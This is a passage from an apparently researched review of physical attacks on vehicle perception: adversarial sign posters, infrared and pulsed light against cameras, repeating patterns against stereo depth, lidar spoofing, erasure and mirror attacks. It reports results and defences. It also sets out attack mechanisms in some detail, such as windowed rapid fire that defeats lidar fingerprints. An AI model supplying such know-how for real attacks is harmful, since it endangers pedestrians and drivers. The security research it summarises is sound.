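| Sun (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloud (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall rate was 83.3%. At night, the false stop sign failed mostly at longer distances, while darkness barely affected the false speed limit.

The posters also worked on detectors that the researchers had not used to make them. On a sunny day, viewed from straight ahead, the false stop sign fooled six such detectors, with average success rates ranging from 64% for YOLO v4 to 100% for Faster R-CNN. Beyond 25 metres, it fooled YOLO v4 in only 17% of frames. Ma and colleagues also report 97% success against the sign recognition of two production cars.

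Older attacks transferred far worse. In a digital comparison, a 2019 attack that adjusts individual pixels succeeded in 98.6% of images on the detector it was made for, but in no more than about 20% on any of seven others. The newer posters show that whether attackers need to know the model depends on how they make the pattern. A manufacturer that had tested its detector only with the older attack could have wrongly concluded that they always do.

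One reason for the good transfer may be that detectors rely on similar features, which differ from those people rely on. Ma and colleagues generated stop-sign patterns, each missing one feature, and tested them on a detector and 100 people. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of the people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still found a stop sign in 82% of the images. Removing the typical shape lowered the detector's rate to 62%. People seem to depend mostly on the word, and the detector more on shape and colour. An attacker can therefore leave out the word and keep the features the detector responds to. However, Ma and colleagues write that the reasons for the transfer remain poorly understood.

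Most people would not stop for these posters, but many would find them odd. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought the generated image was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues also tried three existing defences that search the image for patches. The strongest reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs, which would make it useless for driving. Another preserved 97% of genuine signs but left the attack's success rate at 83%. The posters resemble ordinary street images, so it is hard to filter them out without removing real signs too. A fourth defence, which compares what the image means with the features the model responds to, caught the posters without text but missed those with text.

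### Infrared light on signs

A sticker or poster stays in the street until someone removes it, so police or road workers can find it. An attacker who uses light can switch it off after one car has passed. If the light is near-infrared, people nearby may not notice the attack, because camera sensors detect wavelengths that human eyes can't see.

In 2024, Sato and colleagues presented an attack that used reflections of an infrared laser to mislead sign recognition. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) notes that such earlier attacks relied on fixed patterns or continuous light and often needed high-power lasers. Its attack uses a rapidly spinning infrared display, whose moving lights blend into a pattern in the camera image. The attacker can change the pattern or trigger it at a chosen moment.

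*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) measured how reliably such an attack works from camera positions that a car might have in different lanes. The average success rate was above 90% in almost all of them. It fell in some positions to the side, where the reflection of the light source became more prominent on the sign. The researchers also drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away, at 10 and 30 km/h, which are low speeds even for a city.

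The researchers expect the attack to work with other cameras because sensors of this type have very similar sensitivity to near-infrared light. That is plausible for the sensor chip, but a filter in front of the chip can block infrared light. Some driver assistance systems deliberately use infrared-sensitive cameras for better images at night. Whether an attacker can use infrared light against a given vehicle therefore depends largely on the camera's optics, which the manufacturer can measure without guessing what attackers will do.

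An attack with visible light can also go unnoticed if the light flickers so fast that people see it as steady. Many cameras read out an image row by row, so a light that changes during the readout leaves stripes across the picture. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack called GhostStripe, which uses LEDs to create these stripes on the camera's image of a sign so that the sign recognition system misreads it.

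### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Light can also disrupt a camera's image before it reaches any detector. A street at night has bright headlights and dark kerbs, and a single exposure can't record both well. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and the long ones collect enough light from dark areas. Merging assumes that the lighting stays the same from one exposure to the next.

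A simplified calculation shows what happens if it doesn't. To compare the exposures, the software can divide each reading by its exposure time T:

reading / T = scene + lamp × (overlap / T)

The scene term is the light the camera would receive per millisecond without an attack. The lamp term is the extra light per millisecond while the attacker's lamp is on, and the overlap is how long the lamp is on during that exposure. If the lamp shines steadily, the overlap equals T for every exposure, so the image gets brighter but the exposures still agree.

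A pulse can fall within one exposure and miss another. Suppose the scene delivers 2 units of light per millisecond, and the camera takes a 50-millisecond and a 1-millisecond exposure. The readings are 100 and 2, both equivalent to 2 units per millisecond. If a pulse adds 100 units to the long exposure only, the readings become 200 and 2, equivalent to 4 and 2 units per millisecond. The software merges the exposures as if they showed the same scene, and depending on how it does this, the result can be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

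Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight cameras in *Lights, Camera, Attack*. Their attacker needs a clear line of sight and a lamp aimed roughly at the lens, but does not need access to the camera, knowledge of the merging software or the detector, or exact synchronisation with the exposures. This attacker is much weaker than the one in most patch experiments.

They tested seven of the cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp 2 metres away. These included an iPhone 16 Pro, a Wyze security camera and several small camera modules, but no camera made for cars. They compared four conditions: no lamp, a steady lamp of matched brightness, a lamp that flashed at random frequencies, and the attack. The steady lamp is an important control because any bright light in the lens can spoil a picture.

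Half of the iPhone's frames and about a third of the Wyze camera's frames lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with the steady lamp. The Wyze camera switched on its night lighting in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty trials with steady or random light. Of the other cameras, two mainly produced brighter images and one lost contrast in parts of the picture.

The brightness figures overstate the attack's effect because they compare the attacked image with one that the lamp has already brightened. On the Wyze camera, the typical brightness was 11 with no lamp, 68 with the steady lamp and 9 under attack. The attack therefore made the image only slightly darker than an ordinary picture of the same dark room. Surprisingly, the bright lamp pointed at the camera did not brighten the picture during the attack.

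One of the seven cameras did not merge exposures, yet 27% to 30% of its frames lost at least half their brightness compared with the two lamp controls. Pulsed light evidently disturbs cameras in ways that don't involve merging. But this camera's frames rarely lost as much as 80%, so the most severe darkening seems to be linked to merging.

Daylight makes the attack much weaker. In simulations with a stronger lamp, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance. On the real iPhone, the typical change in brightness fell from 60 units in darkness to less than 5 at 239 lux, about a thirtieth of the light level on the cloudy day in Ma and colleagues' tests.

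The eighth camera belonged to a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver assistance software openpilot. The researchers installed it in a parked car outdoors and placed the lamp 3 metres in front of it, at camera height. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. In most frames, however, the cone, a speed limit sign and a pedestrian got brighter, and the main problem was glare.

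The openpilot screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when something was in the way, but under attack it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal state, and they write that the test does not establish a failure of detection, sensor fusion, planning or control. The geometry also strongly favoured the attacker. A car at 50 km/h covers 3 metres in about 0.2 seconds, and it covers the 10 metres within which the simulated attack was strong in about 0.7 seconds.

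The fault arises when the camera merges exposures, so it can be detected at that step. Domeke and colleagues wrote software that discards an exposure whose brightness doesn't fit and builds the image from the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, each with three exposures and a corrupted long one, the software found the bad exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The typical brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. Their unoptimised version adds 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 images a second. They did not test pulses that corrupt two exposures at once.

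Commercial cameras output only the merged image, so a car maker usually can't add this check itself and would have to ask the camera supplier. It could also choose a sensor that captures bright and dark detail at the same moment, which the researchers do not expect this attack to affect.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one at nearly the same position. Software finds the same point in both images, measures the shift between them, and computes

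depth = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the point is 10 metres away.

The difficult step is finding the same point twice. For a given spot in the left image, the software tries many shifts in the right image and picks the one with the lowest matching cost, C(d), a measure of how much the two image areas differ. *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out why a repeating pattern causes trouble. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

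C(d) ≈ C(d + n × s) for any whole number n

so a stripe matches its neighbours about as well as it matches itself. If the stripes in the example repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all look right. They correspond to depths of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. The software has to pick one, and only 10 metres is correct.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can control this choice quite precisely with simple repeating patterns designed without machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample the scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. Presumably both steps change the stripes slightly, so a false match can fit a little better than the true one.

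They tested two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. The largest errors they caused on the ZED2 made an obstacle appear 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The formula may partly explain why the error was larger when the obstacle appeared farther away, since in the example above a mismatch by one stripe adds 5 metres in one direction and removes only 2.5 in the other.

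*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system placed part of the car closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack also worked at up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second.

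Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Making an obstacle seem 20 metres farther away is potentially worse, because the vehicle may brake too late. Neither attack requires knowledge of a neural network's internals. But according to the depth formula, the effect of a given pattern depends on the focal length, the spacing of the cameras and the distance to the obstacle. An attacker would need at least a rough idea of these to produce a particular displacement, but might not need it just to cause an error.

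In *DepthVanish*, a printed patch that simply repeated a texture barely changed the depth estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the attack much stronger. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also found block repetition among the most effective patterns. It tested printed patches with a small ground vehicle whose cameras were 1.8 metres above the ground, as on a typical SUV, and 0.3 metres apart. The vehicle drove up to the patches and stopped 2 metres away. Repetition can therefore mislead stereo matching outside the lab, but not every repeating pattern does, and the failed print shows that a digital result may not carry over to the street.

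Light can create false stereo matches without any pattern on the obstacle. *DoubleStar* (2021) used lens flare, the glare that a strong light produces inside a lens, to make a stereo camera calculate false depths, including in daytime.

Stripes on a fence can cause the same stereo error without an attacker, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, calls it a safety problem. Unusually for a camera attack, the weakness can therefore show up in ordinary driving data if the test vehicles pass enough fences. A working adversarial patch almost never turns up by chance.

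Software can also use the similarity scores to look for this fault. If several shifts fit almost equally well, their scores are close together, and the software can treat the depth as uncertain. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed one that uses these scores to detect and suppress false depths. For neural networks, they changed the models to respond differently to repeating patterns. A vehicle that discards a depth estimate still needs another way to determine the distance to the obstacle.

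### Attacks on roads, cars and pedestrians

The survey by Gupta and Passerone covers many targets besides traffic signs, which get much of the attention in this field. Researchers have put posters on the road surface that make detectors report objects where there are none. Patterns that look like dirt on the road have caused lane-keeping software to steer to one side. A printed patch on a car's bonnet prevented YOLO v3 from detecting the car, and electronic displays have shown cameras false pedestrians and speed limits.

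The survey also includes attacks that use very simple means. In one experiment, sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror caused the classifier to label it as 80 km/h. Other experiments used shadows. Retroreflective patches, which send light back towards its source, work only when a car's headlights hit them at night, so someone who inspects the sign during the day could easily miss them.

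The survey appeared in February 2026, seven months before the pulsed-light attack on merged exposures and the stereo attack of *Illusion of Depth*. Some optical attacks leave the scene unchanged. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study physical damage to the lens, which an attacker can cause only with access to the vehicle.

*SoK*, which reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, found that most target a single sensor. It lists limited real-world testing and short-term evaluation among the main gaps. A short test of a sticker or poster can't show whether a fresh print that fools a detector will keep working for months or stop once sun and rain have faded it.

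## Lidar experiments with false returns, erased objects and mirrors

An attacker who aims a laser at a lidar mostly needs to know when the sensor fires, whereas one who prints a patch needs to know or guess how a model responds to patterns. Attackers and lidar makers have therefore competed mainly over timing. Mirrors and reflective sheets need no timing because they redirect the lidar's own light.

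### How false light adds and removes points

To create a point in a given direction, an attacker's pulse has to arrive while the lidar is listening for an echo from that direction, and the exact moment of arrival sets the distance. For an attacker at distance D from the lidar,

false distance = D + c·δ / 2

Here c is the speed of light, and δ is the time between the lidar's pulse reaching the attacker and the attacker firing back. An attacker 30 metres away who fires back at once creates a point at 30 metres, and one who waits 100 nanoseconds creates a point at 45 metres. To create a point at 15 metres, the attacker has to fire 100 nanoseconds before the lidar's pulse arrives (δ = −100 ns), and so has to predict when the pulse will arrive.

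A false obstacle is most dangerous close to the vehicle, so the more threatening injection attacks depend on this prediction. The attacker needs to know the sensor's scan pattern to make it, and *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated roadside attacks, points out that this pattern is often public.

The same laser can erase objects, because a false pulse replaces the real echo if it is stronger. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. If attackers can predict the sensor's timing, they can move all the points on a pedestrian to a spot very close to the lidar, where most lidars discard returns as unreliable. If not, they can fire so rapidly that a false pulse arrives whenever the lidar can receive an echo. This scatters the pedestrian's points to random distances, so the detector receives noise where the pedestrian should appear.

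### Nine lidars instead of one

Researchers first spoofed a lidar in 2015 by recording its pulses and sending them back. As the formula implies, the false objects could not appear closer to the lidar than the attacker's device. From 2017, other researchers predicted the lidar's scan so that they could place false points in front of the device, about 10 at first and later about 200. Nearly all of them worked on one model, the 2016 Velodyne VLP-16, which fires in a fixed pattern.

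Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, three older models and six newer ones. On the VLP-16, better optics and electronics let them inject more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, from up to 10 metres away. A car close in front of the vehicle produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. Earlier attackers, with only 200 points, had to find sparse patterns that a detector would mistake for a car. Attackers can now inject as many points as a real car would produce, which also undermines software defences that rely on spoofed objects having too few points.

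Within one scan, the false points typically landed about 10 centimetres from their intended positions, and the whole shape they formed shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next.

The VLP-16 was the only lidar on which the attackers could place false points in a shape they chose. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse created two points at the same distance. The newer models either vary their pulse timing or mark their pulses, so the attackers could not predict them. Much of the earlier literature on injection had therefore described a threat to one ageing sensor, the VLP-16.

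### What random timing and fingerprints prevent

A lidar with timing randomisation varies the interval between its shots. If an attacker's prediction of the interval is wrong by 10 nanoseconds, the false point lands 1.5 metres from its intended place. Sato and colleagues measured how unpredictable the intervals were on the five lidars with this feature. The typical displacement ranged from 1.5 metres on one model to 110 metres on another, enough to scatter the points of a false car so that they no longer form its shape.

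They used these measurements to simulate injection attacks on five detectors. Without randomisation, the detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. Randomisation reduced the averages to between 16% and 34%.

The protection depended heavily on the data used to train the detector. The researchers attacked five ready-made versions of one type of detector, each trained on different driving data. With random timing, the attack succeeded in 10% of cases against the version from Baidu's Apollo and in 100% against the version trained on nuScenes, a public data set. The nuScenes version reports a car from as few as ten points, so it hardly matters if the rest are scattered. The same sensitivity made it much harder to hide objects from it with a removal attack. Tuning a detector against one kind of attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

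Randomizing the lidar's pulse timing does not stop an attacker who fires continuously, because the attacker does not need to predict that timing. In an outdoor test of this attack, Apollo's detector missed all five cars in front of the lidar for more than 10 seconds.

Pulse fingerprinting worked better against removal. The fingerprint of the Hesai XT32 is apparently the random interval between paired pulses, and rapid fire removed only about 2% of its points. The researchers then simulated a vehicle running Apollo's software at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, with removal starting at various distances from the car. The vehicle never crashed with the XT32, but with each of three other lidars it crashed in all ten runs when removal started 18 metres or more before the car.

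One might expect lidar makers to use longer and more complicated fingerprints. But rules on eye safety limit how much laser power a lidar can emit in a given time. If it sends N pulses for each measurement, each pulse can have only 1/N of the power, and as Sato and colleagues estimate,

range ≈ (range with one pulse) / √N

A lidar that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Using several pulses would therefore shorten the range on every trip to protect against an attack that may never happen. Wavelengths that are safer for the human eye would ease this trade-off. Sato and colleagues recommend random timing for all lidars because it doesn't reduce range or endanger eyes.

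### How the fingerprint failed

The XT32's good result lasted about a year. In February 2025, largely the same team returned with a stronger attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, start from the fact that a sensor has to allow some tolerance when it checks the interval. Some false pairs will fit by chance, and in an ideal case

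chance of acceptance = min(1, tolerance / spacing)

where the spacing is the time between the attacker's pulses. If the spacing is ten times the tolerance, about one measurement in ten accepts a false pair. If the spacing is no larger than the tolerance, they all do. What had protected the XT32 was heat: a laser that fires this rapidly overheats, and its pulses become too weak to replace the real echo.

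The researchers got around this by firing rapidly only while the lidar scanned the object they wanted to hide, which let the laser cool down for the rest of each rotation. They needed to know the scan timing only roughly and did not have to predict individual shots. They obtained the timing by detecting the lidar's own light.

They tested the method indoors, with the device 2 metres from a stationary lidar, on a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, which is large enough to cover at least 95% of the objects more than 6 metres away in a widely used driving dataset. The attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all the points of another fingerprinted model, the Hesai AT128, whereas continuous fire had removed at most about 20% from either. Continuous fire was enough against a third model because its fingerprint was so simple.

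Doubling the window's width to 40 degrees reduced the share of points removed on the XT32 to 58%, because the laser had less time to cool. Outdoors, the researchers attacked the XT32 while a real car stood 12 metres away, and Apollo's detector missed the car in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

All of these tests used stationary lidars. Earlier attempts on moving targets had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. Aiming gets harder with distance, since a one-degree error moves the beam 1.7 metres at a range of 100 metres. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that locates a lidar by the infrared light it emits and turns to follow the lidar as it moves.

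The team rented a private test road and placed the device 2 metres to the side of the lane. A pedestrian stood 10 metres in front of the device, also 2 metres from the lane. A person drove the car towards both, starting 100 metres from the pedestrian and 110 metres from the device. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and counted how often a detector missed the pedestrian.

The table gives results at 60 km/h for the Livox Horizon, a lidar with random timing, under continuous fire, and for the fingerprinted AT128 under the newer attack. The "no attack" columns come from the detection rates the researchers measured with the attack device off.

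| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: missed under attack | Horizon: missed, no attack | AT128: missed under attack | AT128: missed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

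With the Horizon, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack, so the attack must explain nearly all the misses. The attack worked in at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 metres away. A car at 60 km/h needs that distance for braking alone, so at that speed it can't stop in time if it first detects the pedestrian 20 metres away.

The headline figure for the AT128, 100% down to 40 metres, overstates the result. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so there is no sign that the attack had any effect there. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their device failing to pick up the lidar's light in some scans, and they expect a better receiver to help. But the detector was also unreliable on this sensor even without the attack.

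A vehicle with the AT128 might still have stopped. If its software recognises the pedestrian at 30 metres and takes half a second to react, the vehicle has about 22 metres left and needs 20 to brake. That leaves a margin of only about 2 metres, and it assumes that detecting the pedestrian in half the scans is enough for the software to brake.

The samples are also small. A car at 60 km/h crosses a 10-metre band in 0.6 seconds, enough time for six lidar scans at 10 scans per second. Four runs give about 24 scans for each figure in the attack columns, so the difference between 96% and 100% is about one scan.

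The distance of 110 metres can give the wrong idea of how long the attack lasted, because it was measured from the device, whereas the braking distance was measured from the pedestrian. The car travelled 80 metres, from 100 to 20 metres before the pedestrian, which takes 4.8 seconds, or 48 scans. The researchers scored only the last 3 seconds, or 30 scans, from 70 metres onwards, when the car had reached full speed.

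To cause a collision, an attacker has to keep an object hidden until it is too late to brake. In the earlier simulations at 40 km/h, removing it over the final 18 metres, about 1.6 seconds, was enough. An attacker who can reach 110 metres gains time to aim, but still has to hide the object during the last part of the approach.

### What the moving test assumed

The device turned only from side to side, so Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and set the device to the lidar's known height. On a hill or a bumpy road, the beam could pass above or below the sensor. Sato and colleagues argue that fast driving mostly happens on flat, straight roads, and that tracking both horizontally and vertically is feasible at low speed.

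The device cost about $2,300, plus about $11,000 of laboratory equipment, some of which an attacker could replace with much cheaper parts. It tracked one lidar, and attacking a vehicle with several might require several devices. The tests didn't include any proprietary sensors designed by robotaxi companies such as Waymo, so the results don't show whether those can be attacked in the same way.

The team also created a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. They used an older lidar with a predictable scan, and between 20 and 30 metres from the wall they injected about 1,000 points per scan. Such an attack may need to work for only a few scans, because braking hard once can cause a crash. This method would not work against a lidar with random timing.

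### Two runs with driving software in control

A person was driving in the fast tests. To test how driving software would react, Sato and colleagues used a small automated vehicle running Autoware, a popular open-source driving system. The vehicle's lidar was again an older model without random timing or fingerprints, and its software used a simple clustering method to group nearby points into objects.

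The researchers placed an inflatable car in the vehicle's path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before it. Under the removal attack, the vehicle failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In the injection test, the vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there while the attack continued.

These runs show that a laser beside the road can make driving software hit an obstacle or stop when nothing is in the way. Sato and colleagues ran them at only 5 km/h to avoid damage, and they consider the same outcome very likely at higher speeds. The high-speed tests support this for the sensor and the detector, but the study did not include an attack on a vehicle that was both moving fast and driving itself. The sensor involved in the crash also lacked the protections of newer ones.

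### What a sensor can do about it

Fingerprints based on timing alone have failed, so Nonaka and colleagues also give each pair of pulses a random strength ratio. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same and the lidar can check it. A false pair that happens to have the right interval will probably have the wrong ratio.

The 73% of measurements that this saved may well be enough to keep most pedestrians visible, if an attacker can do no worse. In the test on the moving car, a removal attack apparently had to erase at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector. But Nonaka and colleagues tested only the continuous-fire attack from 2023, not the newer attack that defeated the XT32. Their prototype also detected dark surfaces only up to 50 metres away, which they attribute to the optics of the test set-up.

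Software can at least raise an alarm. Sato and colleagues think the region of random points left by a removal attack should not be hard to detect. The vehicle could then slow down, as a human driver would in fog. The attacked point cloud no longer contains enough structure to recover the lost scene, so *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* reconstructs it from the full waveform, the light signal before the sensor reduces it to points.

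False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each scan to earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disturbed this matching by injecting false walls that moved between scans. In simulations, the moving walls caused position errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for an earlier attack with a static wall. The attack also succeeded almost every time in an indoor test with a real VLP-16 lidar. As a defence, the researchers compared the estimated movement with measurements from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which lasers can't affect, and detected 97% of the errors from spoofing. They expect the attack to be less effective on newer lidars because it relies on a known scan pattern.

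Most of this evidence comes from one team. Kentaro Yoshioka of Keio University co-wrote the pulse-marking study, *D-SLAMSpoof* and both studies by Sato and colleagues. The team openly reports the limits of its attacks, but its papers do not independently confirm each other.

### Mirrors that hide or create objects

Random pulse timing and pulse fingerprints do not protect a lidar against mirrors, because a mirror changes only the path of the lidar's own light, which still returns with the expected timing and fingerprint.

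A mirror can hide an object by standing in front of it and reflecting the pulses elsewhere. It can also create one. A pulse that hits the mirror may continue to a wall, bounce back to the mirror and return to the lidar from there. The sensor assumes a straight path, so it calculates

false distance = (lidar to mirror) + (mirror to wall)

and places the point in the direction in which it fired. If the mirror is 6 metres away and the wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a surface 10 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing but empty road.

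In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in a car park with a modern 128-channel lidar on the roof of a car. To hide an object, they put a mirror between the stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tried. Autoware's map of the surroundings then marked the area as free, although the cone and the mirror were standing there.

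The mirror is dangerous because the lidar detects neither it nor the cone behind it, so the car has no reason to stop. An ordinary board would also hide the cone, but the lidar would detect the board. An attacker would have to place the mirror in the vehicle's line of sight, where people could see it. The researchers did not let the software drive towards the hidden cone, so this part of the evidence covers the software's map but not how the car would respond.

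Several mirror tiles at the corner of a turn reflected the lidar's pulses and created a false cluster of points in the vehicle's path. With two tiles, the detector reported an unknown object. It reported a car with 65% confidence when there were four tiles and 74% when there were six. The researchers also let Autoware drive the vehicle at 8 km/h with six tiles in place, and the vehicle stopped in every successful attack. Depending on the angle of the mirrors, it stopped well before the turn or braked sharply in the middle of it.

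In a simulation based on these measurements, a car braked from just over 25 km/h to a stop within about a second, and the car behind ran into it. The crash depended on the mirror and also on the simulated car behind, which followed simple rules and reacted late. A driver who kept a longer distance could have stopped.

Windows, wet roads and glossy cars reflect in the same way as mirrors, so a manufacturer can look for the problem in ordinary driving data, as it can for the repeating patterns that mislead stereo cameras. Robotics researchers have known about the problem for years. Yahia and colleagues also tried a thermal camera. The mirror showed up as a cool patch against the warm road, and the false car had no heat of its own. On a hot day the contrast may be too small, and thermal cameras have low resolution, which makes a small or distant mirror hard to see.

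### Cars detected from their shadows

A car blocks the lidar's view of the road behind it, so every real car leaves a gap in the ground points. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, found that some detectors report a car from the gap alone. They laid a flat mirror sheet on the road, which reflected the pulses away from the sensor and left a gap in the point cloud. Across five lidars, the sheet removed between 96.5% and 99.8% of the points on average.

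The fault comes from the training data. The people who labelled KITTI could also see camera images, and they marked cars that the lidar had barely measured. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 had no lidar points and 2,820 had ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels learns that a car can be present without any points on it.

In simulation, the sheet produced a false car in every scan between 11 and 21 metres. For the physical test, Kobayashi and colleagues took 50 scans from each of five distances with a stationary lidar. One detector, PointPillars, reported a car in 100% of scans at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. Another detector reported a car in 98% of scans at 10 metres and rarely or never at the other distances. A car at 50 km/h crosses the simulated range of 11 to 21 metres in about 0.7 seconds, or seven scans. The detectors accepted any object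 with a score above 0.1, so a stricter cut-off might have removed some of the false cars.

The attack failed completely against a third detector, which works from individual points instead of grouping them into cells. It also failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft, two public data sets in which labelled cars must contain lidar points. In the study of nine lidars, however, versions trained on these two sets were the easiest to fool with injected points, so changing the training data can protect a detector against one attack and still leave it vulnerable to another.

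A flat sheet is easy to drive over, and from a distance it looks like a puddle. But it has to stay flat and clean, and rain, wind and passing cars can prevent that.

As a defence, Kobayashi and colleagues counted the points inside each box the detector reported, leaving out those near the ground, and discarded boxes with too few. With suitable settings, this removed every false car in 111 successfully attacked scans and hardly changed the detector's accuracy on ordinary KITTI data. The check does not help against a laser that injects thousands of points. It could also help an attack that erases real objects, since a car left with only a few points would fail the check. In one of their tests, a high threshold occasionally made the lidar detector miss real vehicles without any attack.

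## Tests of complete systems, from product vehicles to sensor fusion

Most of the experiments so far measured an error in a camera image, a point cloud or the output of a single detector. In a complete vehicle, the software may correct that error with an earlier detection or a second sensor, or it may make the error worse. Few studies have tested which happens. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers drove production cars past altered signs.

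### Sign attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on four car models. They name five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't say which one they left out or which car produced which result.

The three attacks were RP2, the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, and two later ones, SIB and FTE. None of the original teams had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and asked the authors for help. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better on the models they targeted.

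The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they had to rely on transfer attacks. They built each pattern against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the printed results on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognises both kinds of sign, one recognises only stop signs and two recognise only speed limit signs. This gives five car-sign pairs and, with three attacks and two detectors, 30 combinations.

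They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed to react to it. The success rate therefore applies to the sign recognition system, not the vehicle, since a person was driving and the display did not affect the driving. Without stickers, every car displayed its signs every time.

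With stickers, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs and the other two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and the published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had used it to fool an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet one of its patterns hid the stop sign in every run.

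Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination reliably. An attack that succeeds 63% of the time on average would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one that succeeds 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row equally often. The low overall rate is better supported because it comes from 90 runs. Wang and colleagues write that many more runs would have taken so long that the daylight would have changed.

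They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car the five brands sold. The researchers tested one model from each of four brands, and other models may have different cameras or software.

### How cars remember signs

One reason for the low success rate may be that the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every trial. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

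A hiding attack on such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car needs to detect the stop sign only once. Suppose the car has 20 chances to detect the sign, and a sticker hides it with a probability of 90% each time. If the chances are independent, the sticker hides the sign all 20 times with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%.

An appearing attack, by contrast, needs to succeed only once. If a poster produces a false sign in only 10% of attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An appearing attack with a low success rate per attempt can therefore be more likely to achieve its goal than a hiding attack with a high one.

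Wang and colleagues turn this into two measures of success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)
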